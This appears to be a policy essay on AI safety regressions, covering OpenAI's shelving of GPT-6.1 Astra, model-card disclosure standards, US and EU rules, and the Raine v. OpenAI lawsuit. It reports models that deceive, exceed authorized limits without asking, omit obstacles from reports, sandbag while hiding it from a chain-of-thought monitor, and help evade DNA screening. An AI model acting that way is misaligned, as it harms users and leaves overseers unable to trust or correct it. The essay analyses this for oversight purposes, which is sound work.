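On 2 May, OpenAI announced new launch rules. It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. Previously, it had used tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It would also block launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B results looked good, and add tests for sycophancy. It planned an early trial with volunteers for some releases.

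The new rules allowed OpenAI to block a deceptive model but set no threshold for how much deception was too much. That December, the company released GPT-5.2 Thinking despite the rise in invented answers about missing images.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October.

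OpenAI withheld the model because of two safety regressions. According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on an evaluation of staying within authorized limits and another of reporting its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was too deceptive and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

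The faults are worse in combination. If a user asked such a model to tidy a shared folder, it might delete another team's files and report only that the folder was tidy. The user would have no reason to look for the damage.

OpenAI gave up a substantial benefit when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that the model promised a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. That ability may also have made it less safe. A model that works alone for longer has more opportunities to exceed its instructions, and one that seldom stops to ask is more convenient but may do something the user would have forbidden.

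Withholding a model from customers does not settle whether the company may use it internally. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI also called for a checkpoint during training, well before any launch decision. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

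### Why the two decisions differed

There was stronger evidence for delaying GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 than there had been for delaying GPT-4o. Astra had done worse than the model already on sale on two evaluations, while GPT-4o had good test results and only the testers' impressions counted against it. But OpenAI also had figures for the regressions in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and released both models, so measurement alone does not explain the decision about Astra.

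Severity probably mattered more. GPT-4o mainly gave people bad answers, which they could ignore. GPT-6.1 Astra could act on files and accounts, so a user might learn of a mistake only after it had done harm. A flattering chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can still do serious harm to someone in a mental health crisis, though. OpenAI did not know it was making that choice in April 2025, since it believed the update was minor.

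The 2025 rules gave staff firmer grounds for objecting because deception could now block a launch, and Jain cited deception. But the rules were already in place when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Thinking, so they cannot have been decisive either.

Public pressure had also grown since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the growing risks of more capable AI to that incident and to early signs that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" hacking threshold. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by 11 September OpenAI was dealing with resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers. Chief executive Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with staff. Releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been especially embarrassing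 for OpenAI that month.

Waiting also did OpenAI fairly little harm. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the announcement, so customers already had new models to use. Demand for Astra was so high that the company had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the delay lasted only weeks.

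Severity and pressure seem the most likely explanations, because OpenAI had both measurements and rules for GPT-5.2 and still released it. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each one mattered. A serious regression at a quiet time, in a model that OpenAI badly needed to sell, would be the test.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra although it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have applied a lower standard. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell which.

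### Should developers decide alone?

Developers know their products better than anyone else. They can read the flagged answers, compare many versions of a model and see how people use it. Over-refusal hurts developers too, because customers complain or leave when a model won't help them. A regulator would probably be blamed much more for approving a harmful model than for delaying a useful one, and could become too cautious. Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, whereas a slow approval process could delay safety fixes along with risky launches.

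These reasons support involving developers in the decision more strongly than they support leaving it to them. The drawbacks of over-refusal and the prospect of higher sales both give a developer reason to release the more permissive model. A developer may lose little when its model helps a fraudster, because the victim may never learn which model wrote the scam email. Approval rules could also exempt urgent fixes or a return to an earlier version.

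In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, compared GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He found it peculiar that people were even debating whether OpenAI should release the model. The comparison suits a model that acts without permission better than one that writes slightly more suggestive fiction, since reasonable people disagree about whether writing such fiction is a fault.

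Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, welcomed the shelving but told Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies reach these decisions. He also warned that companies could capture regulation for their own benefit, so an outside body would need its own safeguards. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI for health at Sheffield, wanted governments to lead in setting enforceable limits. He thought companies' talk of slowing down had changed little.

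Competition strengthens the case for outside rules because safeguards take money and time. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI supports international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop.

The GPT-4o update is a difficult example for both sides. OpenAI had inside knowledge and still made the wrong decision, partly because it gave popularity too much weight. But an outside regulator would have seen the same good test results and might well have approved the update. Independence would have helped only if the regulator had run its own sycophancy test or heard from the testers who had doubts.

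Who should decide depends on who bears the harm. When a safety regression mainly affects strangers or could contribute to a catastrophe, the developer's interests are furthest from those of the people at risk, and an outside body should be able to stop the release. When it mainly affects adults who choose to use the product, the developer can reasonably decide if someone outside the launch team can block the release. That person should answer to the board rather than the head of the product, and hear from staff whose concerns do not appear in the scores.

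### What outsiders can do now

Independent testers can find a regression before release, but they generally cannot make the developer fix it. In a recent case, OpenAI gave SecureBio, which assesses whether AI models could help people misuse biology, access to several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before launch (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

Companies that make custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. In one test, SecureBio asks an AI agent to evade that screening. Earlier OpenAI models refused every request, even with the external biology filters switched off. Under the same conditions, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. That reduced the immediate risk, but SecureBio warned that the help could still be applied to harmful sequences.

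The model had become more likely to help with this task but no better at it. With all its biological safeguards removed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on the test, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the one with the filters off refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would not have directly affected most customers. It still mattered because the model's own refusals are the remaining protection if attackers get around a filter with a jailbreak or OpenAI switches one off for trusted users.

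A perfect score on the test that exposed the fault is limited evidence that OpenAI removed the cause. Barez said of GPT-6.1 Astra that developers need to show that an improvement holds beyond the tests where they found the problem. A correction this large could also make the model refuse legitimate biologists' questions. Testers can check for that with BioTIER, another benchmark SecureBio used, which includes both harmless and hazardous biology questions.

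SecureBio chose its own methods, but it depended on OpenAI for access and to make the fix. Three US proposals from late 2026 would give the government powers that such testers lack. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

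One of the three is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. The other two have further provisions:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

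Evaluators inside OpenAI could have seen the GPT-6.1 Astra results without waiting for a newspaper report. The proposed liability could also matter if a model like that exceeded its instructions and damaged someone else's systems. A power to block dangerous models would probably not cover a moderate rise in hateful or sexual content, so developers would still make most of those decisions.

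## Disclosing the trade

Developers usually decide alone whether to accept a safety regression, so everyone else relies on them to disclose it. A school that knows a new model writes more hateful content can keep the old model, add a filter or change supplier. If the developer leaves the regression out of the model card, the school may not find out until a pupil reports hateful output.

### What a reader needs to know

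To judge an accepted regression, a reader needs the violation rates of both models, the number of prompts, the uncertainty in the difference and a description of the extra violations. The reader also needs to know what users gained, who accepted the loss and why, what safeguards the developer added, and when it will review the decision. A model card could cover all this in under 300 words, as in this fictional entry:

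> Larch 2 breaks our policy on hateful content more often than Larch 1. On the same 2,000 prompts with our filters off, Larch 1 broke the policy on 80 (4.0%) and Larch 2 on 122 (6.1%), a rise of 2.1 points (95% confidence interval: 1.2 to 3.0). Larch 1 alone failed on 20 prompts, and Larch 2 alone on 62. In Larch 2's answers to those 62, reviewers found 47 insulting jokes about a nationality or religion, 13 hateful speeches for fiction, and 2 attacks on a named private person. None called for violence. Reviewers also read 300 answers from each model that our grader had passed, and found one violation in each set. On 2,000 harmless prompts about the same subjects, refusals fell from 14.0% to 5.5%. We trained two stricter versions that matched Larch 1's violation rate, but both refused more than 12% of these harmless prompts. Our chief safety officer, who reports to the board, accepted the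 increase in violations on 4 March. She judged that the help to people writing about history and religion outweighed a rise in mostly mild insults. The whole confidence interval is within the 3.5-point limit we set in January. We have added a filter for attacks on named people. With all filters on, the violation rate is 1.3%, compared with 1.0% for Larch 1, but customers who connect to the model directly do not get our filters. We will review this decision by 4 June, or sooner if user reports of hateful content double.

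This disclosure gives readers enough information to disagree with the company. The owner of a children's website might decide that 47 insulting jokes are too many, while a history publisher might welcome the drop in refusals. Outsiders can check the confidence interval using the numbers of prompts that only one model failed, and the two stricter versions show that the company tried to avoid the loss.

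The fictional company reports violations with and without filters because users of its app will mostly see the filtered rate, while an attacker who gets around the filters will see the unfiltered rate. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that companies should test models for dangerous abilities both before and after adding safety measures, and found that most reported only one of the two.

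For a subject such as chemical weapons, the entry should also say how accurately the model answers questions about it. In Bowen and colleagues' case study, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 both scored 70–75% on a chemistry test. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on that test, and o1 with fewer than 15%. A rise in compliance would be more worrying in either model than in Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored only 45% on the test.

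The entry must also be easy to find. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents from four companies and judged them stronger where an outsider could follow the reasoning from a test result to the decision to release. Longer documents were not always clearer. Google DeepMind spread its case for Gemini 3 Pro across a short model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods. OpenAI's launch-day list of the most important things to know about GPT-6 Astra included the model's loss of monitorability. A list like that is a better place to disclose a regression than page 150 of a system card.

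### How three companies worded their regressions

The table compares three real disclosures with this standard.

| What readers need | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 Instant | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models' rates | No, only the difference | Yes | Yes, for dishonesty and sycophancy |
| Number of prompts | No | No | For the honesty test only |
| Uncertainty | A warning that results vary | A warning that results vary | No |
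| What the extra violations were | A brief description | Partly, for jailbreaks | No |
| Gain set against the loss | Instruction following, but not over-refusal | No | No |
| Who accepted the loss | The council that approved the release | No | No |
| Safeguards added | None mentioned | In ChatGPT, for sexualized text | Training for honesty and against sycophancy |
| Review date | No | No, only a promise to investigate jailbreaks | No |

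Google DeepMind marks regressions in colour. This helps because a plus sign can mean an improvement in one row of the table and a regression in the next, but the colour is lost when someone copies the figures as plain text. The missing rates are a more serious problem.

OpenAI often names regressions in prose. For GPT-5.1, it listed the categories that had got worse and said it was working on them, so customers did not have to find them in a table. But it gave no date for the improvements, and words such as "light" and "slight" left readers guessing how large the regressions were.

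OpenAI was less direct about GPT-5.2. It wrote that both versions "generally perform on par with or better than" their predecessors on forbidden content, although its own table showed that Instant's violation rate for hate had nearly doubled. The word "generally" makes the sentence defensible, but a customer who read only the summary would have missed the worst result in the table.

xAI's table is more informative than Google's, because it shows the old and new rates side by side. The text beside it is misleading. xAI wrote that training the model to be less sycophantic reduced its sycophancy, while the table showed that the rate had at least nearly tripled since Grok 4. Even if both are true, someone who read only the text would conclude that Grok 4.1 flattered users less than Grok 4 did. The text also refers readers to the wrong table for the honesty results. xAI could have prevented the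 misunderstanding by adding that the new model still agreed with users' mistakes more often than the old one.

Anthropic came closer to the standard with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reporting violations and unnecessary refusals for the old and new models in one breakdown so readers could weigh the loss in safety against the gain in helpfulness. Samadi singles out this analysis as valuable because it shows a real trade-off.

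### Which model to compare with

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant scored better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant in every content category but worse than the October version in four. If OpenAI had published only the August comparison, it could have truthfully announced an improvement in every category, and readers would not have known about the four declines.

OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on jailbreaks, but added that it still did better than the October version of GPT-5 Instant. The comparison with an older model is useful context, but a company can usually find one that makes a new model look good.

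The old model's name may not identify it precisely enough. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI compared the new models with the latest versions of the old ones, and warned that the scores might differ from those it published at launch. This is fair to customers, who are using the latest versions, but a reader who compares two cards may find different scores for what seems to be the same model. A developer should compare the new model with the version of the old one that most customers are using, state exactly which version that is, and include a fixed reference model to show whether the baseline has changed over time.

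### Late and missing cards

Disclosure is most useful on launch day, when customers are deciding whether to switch. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 but did not add its finding about lower monitorability until 24 April 2026.

Apart from being late, the section is one of OpenAI's better disclosures. OpenAI dated it, broke the result down by type of test and had people read the cases the monitor got wrong. The losses were concentrated in tests of the model's use of remembered information and tests of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In some sandbagging cases, the model wrote that it should not use a hint but became more likely to choose a wrong answer, so a monitor reading its reasoning would have found nothing suspicious.

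OpenAI may also have had a good reason for the delay. One set of tests in the new section comes from a 2026 paper, so OpenAI probably could not have run every test before the launch. Developers should publish late findings even if the timing looks bad. But a customer who read the card in December has no reason to open it again in April, so the developer should list the change at the top of the card and notify businesses that use the model.

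OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Bowen and colleagues noted that the company had launched its Deep Research tool earlier that year with a "medium" risk rating and a promise to publish a card later. Outsiders learn less from a missing card than from a vague one, because they do not know which tests the company ran. GPT-4.1 may have had no safety regressions, but customers had no card in which to check.

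OpenAI's reason makes some sense for catastrophic risks. A model less capable than one already on the market is unlikely to introduce a new danger of that kind. The argument is much weaker for everyday harms, because a cheap, moderately capable model can write abuse or flatter a distressed user as easily as an expensive one, and may reach more people.

### What laws and codes require

None of the three main sets of rules clearly requires a developer to tell the public about a non-catastrophic regression.

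| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must provide | Must it report a non-catastrophic regression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | A public report at release, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments from large developers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as in California | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | A model report for the EU's AI Office, and sometimes a public summary | Generally no, unless it bears on a large-scale risk |

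#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Hateful answers, sexual content and sycophancy would almost never qualify.

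*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Most of the contents are basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The law encourages but does not require developers to go further and match industry best practice.

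The law also does not require a comparison with the previous model. A developer whose new model refused fewer requests for help with weapons could apparently comply by summarizing the current results, without mentioning that they had got worse. The law sets no deadline for adding new test results to a report after release, so it would not clearly prevent a delay like the one with GPT-5.2.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk or a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework. The ban normally wouldn't cover a misleading statement about sycophancy, but it might if the developer's framework treated sycophancy as a step towards losing control of a model, as xAI's did in 2025. The law would still let the developer argue in its defence that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

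The law is deliberately narrow. A California Assembly analysis called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, which was far more serious than a typical rise in forbidden content.

Some leading models may be exempt from the reporting duty. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most Claude models released that year used less than this. Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*,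 2026), so these models do seem to fall below the threshold. Anthropic publishes long system cards for them anyway, but a less forthcoming company could stop doing so.

#### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York and California require identical transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York will therefore not require developers to report non-catastrophic regressions either.

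New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These incidents involve death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, so a worse score on a content test does not qualify. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules, so the duties may change. Illinois has passed a similar law.

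#### The EU

A developer that follows the EU Code of Practice sends the AI Office a model report, which covers more than the American reports but is mostly not meant for the public. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says developers should publish summaries when needed to reduce risks, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

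The report must also specify how the developer intends the model to behave, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. If a developer deliberately loosened a refusal rule, the AI Office might therefore see the new rule, but a description of intended behaviour would not show an unintended rise in violations.

The Code applies to systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a company might apply the Code, lists deception, hallucination and bias among the tendencies to consider when choosing which risks to assess. A large rise in deception could therefore belong in a model report if it increased the risk of losing control of the model, though a moderate rise in insults probably would not.

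Business customers may have a better claim to the information than the public. The AI Act requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A new tendency to invent answers about missing images could reasonably count as a limitation. But the developer might be able to comply by describing the limitation without saying that the previous model was better.

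### Bad press and the reward for silence

A company that reports a regression may get worse headlines than one that hides it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's regression made news because Google published the figures. If a rival releases no comparison with its previous model, journalists have no regression to report, and the rival's model may look safer. A communications team that noticed this would have a strong argument for leaving out the next bad result.

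Some evidence suggests that the effect is limited. Google has continued to publish changes in violation rates for its main Flash models, and OpenAI put Astra's loss of monitorability near the top of its launch-day overview. Withholding safety results can also bring bad press, as Google found when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. But outsiders can't count the regressions that companies didn't disclose, so the effect could be much larger than it looks.

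Disclosing more would partly solve this problem. A journalist who read the fictional Larch 2 entry could still write that hateful content had risen by half, but could also report that most of the extra violations were insulting jokes and that needless refusals had fallen by more than half.

Fuller cards will not help much if only the candid companies publish them. Requiring every company to disclose its bad results would remove the advantage of staying silent. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The legislatures of California and New York found that some developers' voluntary disclosures were not consistent or sufficient. They applied that reasoning to catastrophic risk, but it holds at least as well for everyday harms, because developers have published so few comparable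 rates for them.

A duty to report could backfire if it covered only the tests a company chose to run, because the easiest way to avoid reporting regressions would be to stop testing for them. The law would therefore have to name the subjects every large developer must test, and the list would need regular revision as newer models made the tests obsolete.

Someone would also have to check the results. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies disclose their evidence and government bodies can verify it. Independent auditors could do some of this work. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports on new state standards that the governor's office calls the first of their kind in the country. An auditor who could see the test logs would know whether a company that reported no regressions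 had found any.

A detailed entry could show attackers where a model is weak, so developers have good reason to withhold the prompts and the wording of successful jailbreaks, but rarely the violation rate. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already offer a workable compromise for the reports they cover. A developer may remove details to protect security or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

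The most useful new rule would require large developers to publish violation and over-refusal rates for the old and new models on a short list of everyday subjects, with the number of prompts for each. Companies that already compare each model with its predecessor have most of these figures by launch day, so publishing them would take little extra work.

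## What happened after restrictions were loosened

Safety tests can show that a new model breaks policy more often, but not whether those violations harmed anyone. The most serious claim that loosened rules caused harm is in Raine v. OpenAI, a lawsuit over the death of a 16-year-old. No reported ruling has decided whether that claim is true.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in California on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT running on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a suicide note. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they also accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o's release to compete with Google, and wanted ChatGPT to check users' ages and automatically end conversations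 about suicide methods.

Two months later, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* for the family added the claim that OpenAI had weakened its rules twice to keep people using ChatGPT.

| Date | What OpenAI's rules required | What the family alleges |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
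| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, offer crisis resources, do not change or quit the conversation, and do not encourage or enable self-harm | OpenAI dropped the refusal rule five days before launching GPT-4o |
| 12 February 2025 | Much the same, with more detail on showing empathy | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked only for extra care |

The published rules support part of this account, since OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse with an instruction to stay in the conversation. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that this was an "intentional decision" to put engagement first, but that motive remains an allegation. The 2022 rule also seems narrower than the family claims, because a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless is not obviously asking for content that promotes self-harm.

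The claim about February 2025 is weaker. According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the family's case, OpenAI downgraded its ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care. OpenAI (2025) put the subject under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations", but the rule there was still that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The family's lawyers acknowledge this and argue that the ban was ineffective. OpenAI also made the ban a platform rule, which users and developers cannot override and which takes precedence over its guidance on staying in the conversation. In its example of a user asking about suicide methods, the model declines and offers a crisis line.

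The replies that the family describes would therefore have broken the February rules. A stronger argument for the family is that staying in the conversation made the ban harder to keep. The complaint quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment, on the day of the lawsuit, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It adds that GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of single requests for self-harm instructions but 73.5% on a later test with longer conversations. The later test may also have used harder prompts, so length may not explain the whole difference.

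#### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was to blame for Adam's death (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said that the family had quoted the chats selectively and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also alleged that Adam had told the chatbot about increasing his dose of a medication that he said made him suicidal. Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and objected to OpenAI accusing Adam of breaking its terms of use. These arguments concern Adam's circumstances and conduct, so they do not settle whether the rule changes altered the model's replies.

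In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re*, dated 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the case with 11 other lawsuits, which OpenAI supported and Adam's father opposed. Murphy put all 12 on hold until a trial judge was assigned. They will proceed in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

More lawsuits followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The growing number is a reason to investigate, but it is not proof. The eight state complaints share the same lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations.

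### Why one death cannot settle the question

The timing of Adam's ChatGPT use is not enough to separate the effect of the rules from other causes. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, four months after the first rule change, so his chats don't show how it would have responded to him under the 2022 rule. According to the complaint, he and ChatGPT first discussed suicide methods in January 2025, before the second change.

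According to the family's figures, self-harm language rose after that change, from 1.6% of his chats in January to 11% in March and 17% in April, while his use grew from a few dozen chats a day to 300. The new rules could have caused this, but so could a worsening of his condition for other reasons, or longer conversations wearing down the model's safeguards. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew that April could not have contributed, because it came out after his death.

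A new rule does not change a model's behaviour by itself. *Introducing the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not program its models explicitly and that they learn from data. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of May 2024 stated that the company had not yet used the document in its current form, though parts came from guidance already used in training. GPT-4o launched five days later, so it had probably learned from that older guidance rather than the new text.

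ChatGPT has so many users that some deaths would follow any change to its rules, including a stricter one. Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and then died by suicide. His estimate doesn't measure how many of those deaths the chatbot caused or could have prevented.

To get better evidence, researchers could start with OpenAI's training records, which should show when the model learned from each set of rules. They could then train two versions that differ only in the rule, as OpenAI did to test safe-completion, and give both the same long conversations. Clinicians could judge the replies without knowing which version wrote them. If the version told to stay in the conversation gave dangerous replies more often, the rule would be the likely cause.

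A staged launch could provide evidence from real use. Suppose a developer gives a randomly chosen half of its users the new version a month early. Dangerous replies in long conversations about suicide rise from 2% to 5% in that half and stay at 2% in the other. Because the developer chose the early users at random, the new version probably caused the 3-point difference. Linking those replies to deaths would require health data on a very large number of people.

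Any such study also has to count the harm done by refusing. Someone who has told nobody else may stop asking for help if the chatbot replies, "I can't answer that." According to the complaint, a group of clinicians proposed a middle course in September 2025, in which the chatbot would say that it is not human and immediately direct the person to someone they trust or a crisis line.

A jury could still find for the family without such a study. It only has to decide whether causation is more likely than not, and it can weigh the full transcripts and testimony about Adam.

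### Adult content and emotional conversations

In 2025, OpenAI tightened its handling of emotional conversations by introducing parental controls and training its models to respond better to psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases. Clinicians found that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*.

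According to the same article, such conversations affected 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users. OpenAI claimed 700 million weekly users that August, so that would be roughly 500,000 to 1 million people a week.

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases. He made the usual argument against over-refusal, writing that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people with no mental health problems. He also wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", but he gave no evidence for this in the post. He promised a version with more of GPT-4o's personality within weeks, and erotica for verified adults in December.

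The more personable version that Altman promised was probably GPT-5.1, which OpenAI launched on 12 November and described as more conversational. This is an inference from the timing, since OpenAI does not mention the promise in its safety document for the model. GPT-5.1 did worse than its predecessors on the new emotional reliance test.

OpenAI did not allow erotica in ChatGPT in December as planned. By September 2026, it had postponed the change repeatedly and had no launch date, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. The existing restrictions on erotic content still applied, so there are no results from the largest loosening that Altman announced.

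OpenAI tightened restrictions for teenagers on 18 August 2026, when it launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. This version has stricter limits on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content, and it may not suggest that it has feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls this an admission that OpenAI could make the adult version safer and chooses not to. The criticism is fair for simulated affection, which can mislead a lonely adult as well as a child. It is less convincing for violent or sexual material, because stricter limits would deny adults fiction and information they are entitled to.

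### Repairs in later versions

GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1. OpenAI said the new model improved especially on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. This was true, except that GPT-5.2 Instant scored slightly worse on emotional reliance.

The repair shows that a developer can sometimes reverse a drop in safety scores within weeks, but it does not show how users fared in the meantime. OpenAI had said it would keep measuring GPT-5.1's replies in real use, but when it launched GPT-5.2, it reported only benchmark results for these subjects.

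Another apparent regression may have been partly a measurement error. GPT-5.1 Thinking had done worse on self-harm prompts that included an image. When OpenAI reviewed GPT-5.2's failures on the same kind of test, it found that some of them were false positives from the grader, and it concluded that GPT-5.2 met its launch requirements. OpenAI did not say whether false positives had also affected GPT-5.1 Thinking's result.

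In a later update, OpenAI also worked on the weakness at the centre of the Raine case. It trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs from different parts of a conversation, so that it can refuse a request that would look ordinary on its own. The family's lawyers had complained that OpenAI never restored the old refusal rule. OpenAI appears to have partly restored it for minors, since TechSpot reported that ChatGPT is no longer allowed to discuss suicide with users under 18.

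### Testing an age-based safeguard

OpenAI relied on three measures to offset GPT-5.2 Instant's looser handling of sexualized text. Known minors face limits on sexual, romantic and violent role play, among other content. Age prediction extends those limits to users who are probably minors, and ChatGPT has additional safeguards for everyone else.

OpenAI said its tests suggested that the additional safeguards helped, but gave no figures. The safeguards are weakest for minors who claim to be adults and whom the age-prediction system misses. In an invented example, the old model answers 10% of minors' requests for sexual text and the new one answers 30%. If the limits block 90% of the new model's answers to minors the system recognizes, those minors get answers to 3% of their requests, while the minors it misses still get answers to 30%.

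| | Share of minors recognized | Answers that reach minors, per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 55 |
| New model | 50% | 165 |
| New model with age prediction | 90% | 57 |

Even when the system recognizes 90% of minors, the new model is slightly worse than the old one. A developer would need its own version of these figures before saying that age prediction had made up for a looser model.

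The system will also restrict some adults by mistake. If 10% of users are minors, and it flags 90% of them and 5% of adults, a third of the people it restricts will be adults. The developer should report these mistakes as over-refusal, alongside the protection the system gives minors.

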